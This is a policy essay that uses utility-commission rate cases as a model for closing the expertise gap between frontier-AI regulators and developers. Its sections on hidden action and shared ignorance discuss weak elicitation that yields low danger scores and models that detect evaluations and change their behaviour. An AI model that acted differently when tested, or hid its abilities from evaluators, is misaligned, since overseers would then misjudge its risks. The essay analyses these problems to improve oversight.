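# Closing the expertise gap between AI regulators and developers: what utility regulation offers

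## How utility commissions question companies, and who oversees frontier AI

A utility commission is a public body, usually of a US state, that sets prices and service terms for companies selling electricity, gas, water or telephone service. The modern form dates from 1907, when Wisconsin and New York gave commissions broad powers over rates and service. Ever since, commissions have faced an expertise gap, meaning that they know less about a company's operations than the company does and are less able to analyse them. The company runs the plants, keeps the accounts and forecasts demand, while the commission has a limited staff and sees mostly what the company shows it.

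Officials who oversee frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, face a version of the same problem. A developer may state that a new model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, or that its safeguards will stop people who try. To check such a claim, an official needs access to the model, people able to test it, and a legal means of getting both. Commissions are worth studying here for how they get and test information. Whether anyone should control the price of AI is a separate question, as are commissions' decisions about electricity for data centres. *The Hidden Regulators*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, treats those decisions as an indirect form of AI regulation.

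### Why states regulate utilities

Running a second set of power lines down the same street would be expensive and would benefit residents very little. Economists call this a natural monopoly: one company can serve the area more cheaply than two could. In such cases, states have usually let one company have the territory, and in exchange it must serve everyone there who asks. Because customers cannot go elsewhere, a commission has to limit the price, as competition otherwise would. Legislatures first set up commissions, as CSMaP puts it, to protect the public from "the excesses of powerful utilities".

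Commissioners cannot set prices as low as they like, though. The US Constitution forbids government to take private property without just compensation, and in *Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944) the Supreme Court held that a utility's investors should earn about what they could earn on businesses of similar risk, and enough for the company to keep its credit and raise capital. The company may sue if prices are far too low to provide that return, and customers overpay until the next rate case if prices are far too high. So the commission needs to know what the service costs, which the company knows best.

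### The number at stake

Most of a rate case, the court-like proceeding in which a utility asks a commission to approve its prices, concerns one figure: the revenue requirement, the total the company may plan to collect from customers in a year. The formula is

revenue requirement = operating costs + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs include fuel, wages and repairs. Depreciation spreads the cost of long-lived equipment over the years it is used. The rate base is roughly what investors have put into plant that serves customers, less the depreciation customers have already paid. The allowed return is the annual percentage the commission lets the company earn on the rate base.

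Take a company with operating costs of 300 million dollars, depreciation of 80 million, taxes of 40 million, a rate base of 2,000 million and an allowed return of 7 percent. The return comes to 140 million, and the revenue requirement to

300 + 80 + 40 + (7% × 2,000) = 560 million dollars.

At 6 percent, the return would be $120 million and the total $540 million. Each percentage point is therefore worth $20 million a year until someone brings another case.

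In practice the experts argue over only one part of the 7 percent, the return to shareholders. If lenders supply half the capital at 4.5 percent and shareholders supply the other half at 9.5 percent, the average is 7 percent. Contracts set the interest on the debt, so hardly anyone disputes it. The return shareholders need is a matter of judgement, and finance experts estimate it with models that give different answers depending on the comparison companies and growth forecasts used. Cutting that return from 9.5 to 8.5 percent saves customers 10 million dollars a year, plus somewhat more from lower income tax on the profit.

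A factory owner who pays 5 percent of the utility's revenue would save about $1 million a year from the $20 million reduction, and can sensibly spend a few hundred thousand dollars on an expert witness. If the reduction were instead split evenly among a million customers, each household would save $20, which is too little to justify hiring an expert. Many states therefore have a consumer advocate, a permanent public office with a legal duty to represent customers before the commission. A few also make the utility pay outside groups' reasonable costs of taking part.

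### A rate case from filing to appeal

The company usually opens the case at a time it chooses, typically when its costs have outrun its revenue. It files the prices it wants, along with sworn written testimony from managers and hired experts, financial schedules, and supporting workpapers. The figures cover a test year, a past or forecast twelve-month period that represents the years when the new prices will apply. The company also carries the burden of proof, so it loses any point on which it doesn't produce enough evidence to persuade the commission. The commission normally suspends the new prices while it investigates, and many state statutes give it between seven months and a year to finish.

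Commission staff then review the filing, and much of this work is bookkeeping. Accountants match the claimed costs against the ledgers and look for one-time expenses that the company has recorded as annual. Engineers check whether the new substation in the rate base is running. In many states, some staff then join the case as a party, with their own lawyers and witnesses, while a separate group advises the commissioners. Rules bar all parties from arguing the merits with a commissioner off the record.

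Outsiders enter as intervenors, people or groups whom the commission admits as parties, with the right to see evidence, question witnesses and file their own. What they want varies a good deal:

- The company wants the full 560 million, and recovery of money it has already spent.
- Commission staff generally look for prices that are reasonable for customers and still leave the company financially sound.
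- The consumer advocate wants lower bills, above all for households.
- Large industrial customers want a lower total too, but they also want households to bear more of it.
- Environmental groups may care less about the total than about which plants the company builds or closes, and groups for poor customers press for discounts and limits on disconnection.

Disagreement among the company's opponents is useful to a commission. After the commission sets the total the company may collect, it must decide how to divide that total among classes of customer, and the industrial group and the consumer advocate will each look for the weak assumption in the other's cost study.

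The next step is discovery, in which parties send the company written questions and receive documents and answers before the hearing. A large case involves hundreds of questions and sometimes thousands. The company has a fixed time to answer, often a couple of weeks or less, and a party that gets an evasive reply can ask the presiding judge to compel a better one. Lawyers and experts for the other side commonly get to read even trade secrets, under a protective order and after signing a non-disclosure agreement. In the worked example, an opponent of the 7 percent would ask for the spreadsheet that produced it, the list of companies the expert compared, the reasons for leaving others out, and the testimony the same expert gave in other states. The opponent can request all of this without knowing where the error is, but needs someone who can read the spreadsheet.

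After receiving the answers, staff and intervenors file their own testimony. One witness may recommend 6 percent and show the calculation; another may argue that 15 million of the 300 million in operating costs is imprudent or belongs to an affiliate. The company files a rebuttal, and the others can often respond to it. By then the parties have usually narrowed a filing of thousands of pages to a few dozen disputed points, each with a dollar value and at least two worked-out positions. Commissioners can decide between these positions even though they could never have audited the whole company.

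An administrative law judge or the commissioners then hold the hearing. Witnesses have already given their evidence in writing, so most of the time goes to cross-examination. The commission must base its decision on the record, which consists of the filed evidence, the testimony and the transcript. Very often, however, the parties settle first. A settlement saves months of legal fees, and the commission still has to find it reasonable before approving it. But in what lawyers call a black-box settlement, the parties agree on a total, say 550 million, without agreeing on the return or on any disputed cost. This sets a price for customers without establishing whether the company's expert was right about the 7 percent.

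If the parties don't settle, the judge usually drafts a proposed decision, the parties object to it, and the commissioners vote on a written order with findings and reasons on each disputed point. A losing party can ask for a rehearing and then go to court. Judges on appeal ask whether the commission stayed within its legal powers, whether it followed its own procedures, and whether substantial evidence in the record supports the result. They seldom redo the commission's calculations. The possibility of appeal gives commissioners a reason to explain their decisions and parties a reason to submit evidence early, since a court will generally not consider anything new.

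### Who oversees frontier developers in December 2026

No American body puts a safety claim about an AI model through a comparable sequence. The United States has a few new state laws and some voluntary federal arrangements, and Europe has two institutions with very different powers. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, counts three states with frontier AI laws: California, New York and Illinois. It defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up.

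| Body or instrument | Basis and date | What it may demand | What it may forbid or punish |
|---|---|---|---|
| California: Office of Emergency Services, Attorney General | SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety framework, transparency and incident reports, summaries of risk assessments | Cannot block a release; penalties up to $1 million |
| New York: new office in the Department of Financial Services | RAISE Act, in force 1 January 2027 | Similar documents, plus a disclosure statement; the office may write rules | Bars large developers that have not filed and paid; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
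| Illinois: emergency management agency, Attorney General | SB 315, in force 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 | Similar documents, plus a yearly outside audit | Cannot block a release; penalties up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Agreements with developers | Early access to models, if the developer consents | Nothing |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September 2026; first deadlines 31 December 2026 | Internal controls, auditors and board review, as pledges | Nothing |
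| EU AI Office | AI Act; enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Documents, information, access to the model for evaluation | Restriction, withdrawal or recall of a model; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government body, founded in 2023 without statutory powers | Access by agreement | Nothing |

The three state laws are similar. According to a law firm's comparison, Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), all three cover models whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and place the heavier duties on "large" developers, those with more than 500 million dollars in annual revenue. All address catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a model contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage,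 in a single incident. A large developer must publish a safety framework describing how it assesses and limits such risks. California's law also lets companies and the public report critical safety incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, according to the Governor of California's summary at its signing (2025), and the legislative digest that CalMatters reproduces adds a duty to send that office summaries of certain catastrophic-risk assessments. Officials therefore receive documents, but the statutes do not provide for a proceeding in which another party may question the developer about them, or in which an official must rule on whether the evidence supports the developer's claims.

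New York comes closest to setting a condition on doing business. Under the text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, even in part, without a current disclosure statement on file and its share of the administrative costs paid. The items the section lists are names, addresses, owners and contact people, and it gives no ground for turning a developer away because a model is dangerous, as a safety licence would. The penalty for failing to file, after notice and a hearing, is 1,000 dollars a day. That is 365,000 dollars a year, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that brings a company under the rule. Another clause may let the office ask for more, since it requires the statement to contain "all the information required by the office". The law firm Wiley notes in *New York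 Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the office also has rulemaking authority. It is uncertain how far the office could use the two together to ask for evidence about safety, and it will remain so at least until the law takes effect in January.

Federal access to frontier models depends on the developer's consent. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tests models before release under agreements with the companies. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026 (GigaLaw, *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*). An executive order of 2 June added a voluntary government review of new frontier models. Three months later, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) objected to a confidential process and asked the president to publish the review framework. A utility commission's record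 is mostly open, so a customer who distrusts a decision can read how the commissioners reached it. While the AI review framework remains unpublished, the public cannot tell what the reviewers look for or what they find.

In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's term for AI), Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, pledged to set up internal controls, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the rest. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes these pledges and adds that the agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) interprets it as formal self-regulation with a vague reference to later laws. Deadlines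 were set on 3 December. The companies are to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards for their controls in place by 31 January 2027, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The January date also applies to the board committee's first review, but the companies only "aim" to hold that meeting by then, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

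Of the bodies in the table, only the EU AI Office has powers similar to a utility commission's. It works within the European Commission, which under Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act may require documents from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Access for evaluations can extend to source code. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations, so its heaviest duties start at a lower threshold than those in the American states. Britain's AI Security Institute has built up testing expertise but has no such authority, and relies on developers' consent to examine their models.

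It is unclear whether the American state laws will last. No federal statute overrides them, but Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a year of attempts to override them by other means: an executive order in December 2025 that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, a legislative framework in March, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July, under which federal rules would displace conflicting state law. EPIC, a privacy group, disputes that a president or an agency can do this alone. But pressure may lead states to change their laws even without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its broader AI law in May 2026 while suits by xAI and the Justice Department were pending.

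The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports from frontier developers, Baeza Garcia reported in July (*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, 2026). But its preemption clause would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside auditing and incident reporting, which make up most of what the three state laws contain. On 19 November one of the bill's two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, called instead for a federal floor, which would let more protective state laws stand. Democrats take over the House in January, and Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill is already being rewritten toward a federal floor.

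## What kinds of ignorance make up the expertise gap

Whichever of these laws survive, the officials who apply them will know less than the developers do, and what would help depends on why. Officials who haven't seen a test result need access to it, while those who have it but can't follow it need a trained colleague. But the colleague probably can't explain a result that the developer's own scientists don't understand.

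The expertise gap covers four separate problems: hidden information, hidden action, a skill gap and shared ignorance. The first two terms come from economics. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Jean Tirole* (2014) sets out the standard model, in which a regulator sees a company's final costs but not how costly the service was to begin with (hidden information) or how hard managers worked to bring the cost down (hidden action). A company with operating costs of $300 million could have started at $320 million and saved $20 million, or started at $305 million and saved $5 million.

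### Hidden information

Hidden information consists of facts that the company has and the regulator lacks, and that the regulator could use as soon as it learned them. Fuel contracts contain many such facts. Ohio Power had a 20-year contract with the coal supplier Peabody, at prices that by 2007 were well below the market. After a dispute, Ohio Power let Peabody end the contract three years early, at the end of 2008, in exchange for $30 million in cash and a coal reserve valued at $41.6 million. Ohio Power then had to buy replacement coal at market prices, just as a new charge began passing its actual fuel costs on to customers.

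The state commission required a yearly audit of that charge. The first audit found $297 million in fuel costs that the company had not yet collected, and the commission identified the lost contract as one of the main reasons. Ohio Power wanted to count $58.3 million of the settlement against 2008, when the company still bore any fuel costs above its fixed rates. The commission instead credited the whole $71.6 million to customers, then on rehearing let the company keep the share belonging to its wholesale and out-of-state business. Ohio's Supreme Court upheld the order in 2014, according to Court News Ohio's *PUCO Correctly Limited How Much Ohio Power Could Charge Customers*. This work did not require rare expertise, but someone had to see the settlement and connect it to the next year's coal bill.

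Economists disagree about how much this kind of ignorance costs customers. Cicala (2014), in *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, compared power plants before and after states stopped setting their prices by cost, and found that deregulated plants paid substantially less for coal but no less for gas. According to the National Law Review's *Study Quantifies Agency Costs in Fuel Pass-Throughs*, Cicala's explanation is that gas trades on an open market, so regulators could already tell when a plant was overpaying. But Han, Houde and colleagues (2021), in a comment also titled *When Does Regulation Distort Costs?*, used methods less sensitive to unusual plants and found an effect less than half as large and not statistically different from zero. The unusual plants included those of a single company that had renegotiated its coal contracts before anyone began discussing deregulation. Cicala's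 explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than it first appeared.

An unpublished evaluation result is the AI counterpart of the coal settlement. Suppose a developer runs three tests of whether a new model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus, and publishes only the two with reassuring results. An official who read the third result might quickly grasp its importance. California and New York require large developers to send officials risk summaries, but those summaries could leave that result out. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that neither state's statute requires developers to provide the underlying data or gives officials a way to verify the summaries.

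### Hidden action

Hidden action is conduct that the regulator cannot observe and cannot reliably infer from the results. Managers of a regulated company choose how hard to work at holding down costs and how good the service will be, as Joskow observed in *Incentive Regulation and Its Application to Electricity Networks* (2008). For example, a commission can see what a company spent on trimming trees near power lines and how often customers lost power. It can't see whether the crews trimmed the worst stretches or the easiest ones, and a year without storms will make a company that did very little trimming look good. If the company cuts back, the extra outages may not come for several years.

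AI testers make a similar choice about elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform at its best in a test. They can write better instructions, give the model software tools, train it further on the task, or simply let it try again. A low score on a test of dangerous ability may mean that the model lacks the ability, or that the testers didn't try very hard. The number of attempts alone can change the answer. If a model has a 5 percent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt, it will nearly always fail a single trial, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

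1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92 percent.

A developer could truthfully report either figure. It also has worse incentives than the power company. A utility that neglects its trees is embarrassed when they eventually bring down lines, but a developer that puts little effort into elicitation gets the low danger score it was hoping for. Logs of prompts and hours would help an official, who still couldn't tell from them what a more determined tester would have tried.

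### The skill gap

A regulator has a skill gap when it holds the evidence but nobody on its staff can interpret it, though people elsewhere could. Utilities justify new power plants with load forecasts, which are statistical models of how much electricity customers will use. If a company with a peak demand of 5,000 megawatts assumes growth of 3 percent a year, it will forecast a peak of about 6,720 megawatts after ten years. At 1 percent, it would forecast about 5,520. The difference of 1,200 megawatts is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Even if the commission obtains the whole model through discovery, it may still need an analyst who would notice, for example, that the forecast includes a data centre whose owner has also applied to two neighbouring utilities.

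An agency with trained reviewers can still know too little about what it regulates if it has too much to review. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI. Its reviewers can assess any one of these devices, but the total number strains an agency that has lost about 15 percent of its workforce.

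Interpretability reports are harder to evaluate than load forecasts. Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model to learn how it produces its answers. They might report that an internal pattern linked to deception stayed inactive throughout the safety tests. A reader then has to judge whether the pattern tracks deception and whether the model could deceive people without activating it. Hiring a specialist would close part of the gap, because a specialist could catch a badly designed experiment. But the specialist may not know how much the researchers missed, and the researchers may not know either.

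### Shared ignorance

Neither the company nor the regulator can answer some questions, no matter what the company discloses or whom the regulator hires. When a utility builds the first reactor of a new design, its managers don't know when they will finish, because no one has yet done the work in that order with those parts. Unit 3 at Plant Vogtle in Georgia was planned for 2016 but entered service in 2023.

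Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, follows the economist Friedrich Hayek in making the stronger claim that some knowledge doesn't exist until a person has to decide. Dickinson's example is how much fire insurance to buy for a new house, which owners cannot know before weighing the house, the local fire service and their own tolerance for risk. Dickinson concludes that legislatures should generally avoid laws specific to AI, because such laws would turn guesses into binding rules. The argument has some force against detailed technical requirements, but much less against asking a developer what it knows and how sure it is.

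For AI, the hardest such question is how a model that can recognise a test will behave in ordinary use. Rost cites research in which frontier models detected evaluations with nearly 80 percent accuracy and adjusted their behaviour. The reactor is an easier case because everyone eventually learns its finishing date, even if customers have paid for the delay by then, and because its concrete sets the same way whether or not an inspector is present. A developer could release a model and not know for years whether its good behaviour in testing was typical.

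Companies can also claim not to know things they do know. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, recount that ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. Outsiders thought the question was open when the company already had much of the answer. So when a company tells a regulator that nobody can know when a reactor will be finished or what a model will do, the regulator should first ask to see the company's internal estimates.

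### Where disclosure stops working

Rost argues that mandatory disclosure cannot close the whole gap. Oversight depends on what Rost calls cognitive comparability, the overseers' ability to judge for themselves what they oversee. COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend, easily meets this condition. It predicts little or no better than untrained volunteers. Outsiders can't check its method, but only because the maker treats it as a trade secret, so forcing the maker to disclose it would restore oversight.

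Rost expects disclosure to fail with frontier models for two reasons. First, a model may behave well only when it detects a test, which Rost calls adversarial opacity. An evaluator could then have full access to the model's training logs and weights (the learned numbers that determine its output) and still be unable to tell what it will do in use. Second, when a company writes the safety standard, runs the tests and interprets the results, no outsider is in a position to reject its conclusions. Rost calls this "self-referential opacity", a term that appears in the paper's title.

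Economists' accounts of hidden information assume that a regulator could understand the facts once it had them. Rost thinks this will stop being true as models improve, because the models' abilities grow while their overseers' abilities stay roughly the same. Officials couldn't simply trust a model as they would a human expert, either. People can reasonably trust an expert they don't understand partly because rival experts check the work, and a model that surpassed every human in its field would have no such rivals.

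The paper's evidence for a general pattern is thin, as Rost acknowledges. One author rated six arrangements on six criteria, including legitimacy and accountability. The AI developers' voluntary commitments rated worst, with every criterion strained or failing. But they combine the most capable systems with the weakest institutions, so it is impossible to tell from the ratings which of the two caused the trouble. The FDA oversees more complex technology than sentencing tools such as COMPAS, but it has the legal power to recall products and had only one strained criterion, against three for the sentencing tools.

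The same paper classes most current failures of AI oversight as fixable with better institutions or more resources, which is part of the best reply to Rost. An official with the legal power to shut down a model can do so without understanding how it works. Self-referential opacity ends once an outside body can examine the tests and reject the developer's conclusions, as the EU AI Office now can.

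Much of what matters about a developer's safety work is also ordinary, checkable fact. An official can use documents and interviews to find out whether the developer ran the test before or after deciding to release the model, and whether it tested the version it released. The official can also find out how many hours the testers had, whether any of them objected to the conclusion, and whether customers get the same safeguards that the testers tried to break. Similarly, a commission's engineer can find out that a substation isn't running without being able to design one.

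This reply is strong for now, since a developer that skips a test or hides a result can mislead officials even with an ordinary model. But an official could confirm all those facts and still not know how the model behaves when it detects no test. Rost is probably right that more paperwork will not help officials learn that.

### The jurisdiction trap

A regulator may be unable to obtain even ordinary facts if it must first prove that it is entitled to them. Normally a regulator establishes that the law covers a company, then demands information, checks compliance and punishes violations. Kwon and Casper show how this sequence can fail for models that a developer uses only internally. Whether the law applies may depend on how much computing power went into training, what the model can do, what employees use it for and whether the company has deployed it. But the regulator cannot compel the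 company to disclose those facts until it has shown that the law applies.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would let the Energy Department request a developer's code, training data and model weights, but the department would have to know which developers to ask. The bill also prohibits deploying a model without complying, and defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful internal model for years, in breach of its duties under the bill, and the department probably wouldn't find out unless an employee came forward or the company released the model.

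The California and New York laws require a large developer to review its risk assessments before deciding to use a frontier model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively", so the developer makes the first judgement about whether its use counts. Officials will learn from New York's required filings which large developers operate there, but not which models they run internally.

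Utility commissions rarely have this problem, because a power company has a defined service territory and visible wires. It is also well known that OpenAI and Google train frontier models. The problem matters most for little-known developers near a legal threshold and for well-known developers' unreleased models.

### Matching tools to the problem

A regulator may lack information that developers hold, or it may lack staff who can interpret that information. Disclosure laws address only the first problem and hiring experts addresses only the second, so a regulator choosing among the tools in the table has to know which kind of ignorance it faces.

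| Kind of ignorance | Utility case | AI case | Type of tool that could reduce it or limit its harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden information | Terms of a fuel contract | Unpublished evaluation result | Registration, compulsory filings, discovery, rewards for candour |
| Hidden action | Maintenance effort | Effort spent on elicitation | Incentives tied to results, auditors, resident monitors |
| Skill gap | Load-forecast model | Interpretability report | Expert staff, paid outside challengers |
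| Shared ignorance | Finishing date of a first-of-a-kind reactor | Behaviour of a model that may recognise tests | Research, burden of proof, power to refuse |

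## Burden of proof and the power to refuse

A utility commission can rule on questions that its staff don't fully understand, because the utility is the one asking for a price increase. Until the commission acts, the company generally must keep charging the old prices. If the evidence for an increase is weak, the commissioners can reject it without working out the true cost themselves, so the company has a strong incentive to supply the missing evidence.

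### Who loses when the evidence runs out

When a utility proposes to raise a rate, it typically has to prove that the new rate is just and reasonable. Under Section 315 of Pennsylvania's Public Utility Code, for example, that burden of proof "shall be upon the public utility".

Lawyers divide that burden in two. The burden of production is the duty to present enough evidence for a point to be worth deciding. The burden of persuasion determines who loses if the decision-maker can't choose after hearing everyone. Suppose a company asks for $15 million a year to trim trees. If it files only the total, it fails the burden of production, and the commission can strike the item even if nobody has objected. Contracts and crew logs would meet that burden, but an expert for the consumer advocate might then testify that the crews billed for stretches they never reached. If the commissioners find the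 two accounts equally believable, they must rule against the company because it also carries the burden of persuasion. If the advocate carried that burden, customers would pay the $15 million on the same evidence.

Federal electricity law puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to change the rate. Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a company that wants to raise a wholesale rate must show that the new rate is reasonable. Under section 206, a customer who wants to lower an existing rate must show that it is unreasonable, and so must the federal commission if it opens the case itself. Missing documents that would weaken the company's case for an increase therefore help the company when a customer challenges the existing rate.

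### Prudence review

A company could not defend every purchase it made in a year, and a commission could not review that many defences. In *Southwestern Bell Telephone Co. v. Public Service Commission of Missouri* (1923), Justice Louis Brandeis described what became the usual solution, which was for commissions to assume that managers had made each investment "in the exercise of reasonable judgment, unless the contrary is shown". Courts at the time required commissions to base prices on the present value of a company's property, which experts often estimated from the cost of rebuilding it. These estimates varied enormously and were very hard to check. Brandeis wanted commissions to start instead from the money investors had prudently put in, which they could mostly read from the company's books.

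Only Justice Holmes joined that opinion, but many commissions moved to Brandeis's approach after the *Hope* decision of 1944 freed them from the older rule. The approach suits an understaffed regulator because an accountant can answer most of the question it raises, whereas the older rule required rival engineers.

The presumption of prudence gives some of the advantage back to the company. The federal energy commission and many states require a challenger to raise serious doubt about an expense before the company must prove that it was prudent. A complaint that a plant cost too much usually isn't enough. The challenger needs something like an internal memo warning of delays, which normally comes out in discovery, or an engineer's comparison with similar plants. So the burden of proof helps a commission much less if nobody opposing the company can understand its records.

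Once there is serious doubt, the commission asks whether managers acted reasonably given what they knew or should have known at the time. It may not use hindsight, so a sensible decision that turned out badly still counts as prudent. But because the test includes what managers should have known, a company can't defend a decision by saying it never did the relevant study.

New York's commission applied this test to the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island. In the 1960s the Long Island Lighting Company had expected to build the plant for less than $100 million, but by 1985 it had spent more than $4 billion. That December the commission ruled that $1.395 billion of the cost was imprudent and that shareholders should bear it. The commission disallowed only the costs it traced to the company's mismanagement, which had made construction slower and more expensive. The company agreed in 1989 to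 close the plant, which never sold power commercially, and customers paid for much of the rest through later rate increases. A disallowance can decide who pays for a bad decision, but only after the money has been spent.

A utility can also lose money without having done anything wrong. Under the "used and useful" test, plant enters the rate base only when it serves customers. In *Duquesne Light Co. v. Barasch* (1989), a group of utilities had planned seven nuclear units in 1967 and cancelled four in 1980. Pennsylvania's commission found both decisions prudent and let Duquesne recover its $35 million share over ten years. But the legislature had just barred companies from charging for plant that wasn't in service, and the state's highest court held that the law blocked this recovery too. The US Supreme Court found no unconstitutional taking. The loss reduced Duquesne's yearly revenue by about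 0.4 percent, and the company could still earn a reasonable return overall. States can relax the test, as Georgia did when it let the utility charge customers for financing costs on the Vogtle reactors during construction.

### What a developer has to ask for

A frontier developer in the United States doesn't need anyone's permission to release a model. The state laws rely on publication and reporting. A transparency report is due before or at release, but no official has to approve it. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require much the same, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The EU AI Office can restrict or withdraw a model, but a developer doesn't need its approval before release either. An official who doubts a safety claim is therefore in the same position as the customer under section 206 and has to build the case from outside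 the company.

The executive order of 2 June left this unchanged. Fortune (2026) reported that the order's voluntary review can last up to a month before release. Section 3(c), quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), says that nothing in it authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act would require developers to give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* points out that the government would still have no power to withhold approval or order fixes.

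The government has nevertheless stopped a release, using export-control authority, a power meant for another purpose. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone. The department did not disclose its concern, which officials later described as a narrow finding about a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). The department lifted the order on 30 June after private negotiations.

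In August, five Democratic senators objected in a letter published with *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. They asked what standard the administration applies and whether a company gets notice, a chance to submit technical evidence, a timetable and an appeal. A utility gets all of these in an ordinary rate case. Without them, a power to refuse doesn't help officials learn anything, because a developer can't be expected to supply the required evidence if it doesn't know what that is.

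### Proposals for approval before release

For a few weeks in the spring, the White House considered a much stronger requirement. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which models would be released "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The chief of staff, Susie Wiles, reportedly played down the comments inside the administration (Tech Policy Press' *Trump Abandons FDA for AI Proposal*). According to King & Spalding, a May draft reportedly proposed a voluntary 90-day review, but the White House withdrew it after David Sacks, its former AI adviser, urged the president to reconsider.

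More than 60 Trump allies had written to ask for mandatory approval. The Washington Post's editorial board was glad the draft was dropped, because even a voluntary review "could have hardened into a government chokepoint" (quoted in The Glittering Eye's *Who Should Regulate What?*).

On 2 June, the day of the final order, OpenAI published its own proposal, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), under which the most capable models would have to undergo an evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation before release. The center could recommend fixes but not block a release, and the developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If the center ran out of time for any reason, including a lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan (2026), in a commentary of the same name for the Institute for Security and Technology,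 concludes that "mandatory" here comes close to meaning "advisory". In legal terms, the developer would have a burden of production but no burden of persuasion, because it would not need anyone's approval to release the model.

Anthropic's framework, published the same month, sets out options for a power to block. Under one, an agency could bar a developer from deploying further models until it corrects a violation. Anthropic (2026) lists as violations a missing report, an outside evaluator who was unqualified or had too little time or access, and a finding by the developer or the evaluator that the risk is significant. The agency might have to prove the violation in court, but an official can prove that a report is missing without understanding the model. This is a clever way around the skill gap, but one of the suggested safeguards would forbid the agency from acting on its own assessment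 of risk. If the developer and its evaluator both wrongly concluded that a model was safe, and had done the paperwork properly, the agency would have to allow its deployment.

The advocacy group ARI would give the regulator more discretion. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes that the government set minimum standards and examine each developer against them. If they disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, development or deployment stops until the dispute is resolved, so uncertainty counts against the developer. In emergencies that the standards don't cover, the burden falls on the government. Officials could halt a model at once, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

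| Law or proposal | What the developer supplies | Who can stop a release | If the evidence is late or incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | Published report | Nobody, on safety grounds | Penalties, after the fact |
| Secure AI Act | Access for the National Security Agency, 21 days ahead | Nobody, on the findings | No approval to wait for |
| OpenAI | Model, for a federal evaluation | Nobody, on the findings | Developer may release if the evaluator is late |
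| Anthropic (one option) | Reports and an outside evaluation | Agency, perhaps only through a court | Agency may seek to block further releases |
| ARI | Safety framework that meets federal standards | Government | Activity halts while a safeguard is in dispute |

Senators have discussed a mixture of these. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would let the government block certain models, subject to challenge in federal court. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that negotiators also debated letting the commerce secretary request proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Together, these powers would amount to a prudence review held in advance. But nobody had published a text by mid-September, and the talks had stalled by the end of that month (Everett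 and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

### Safety cases

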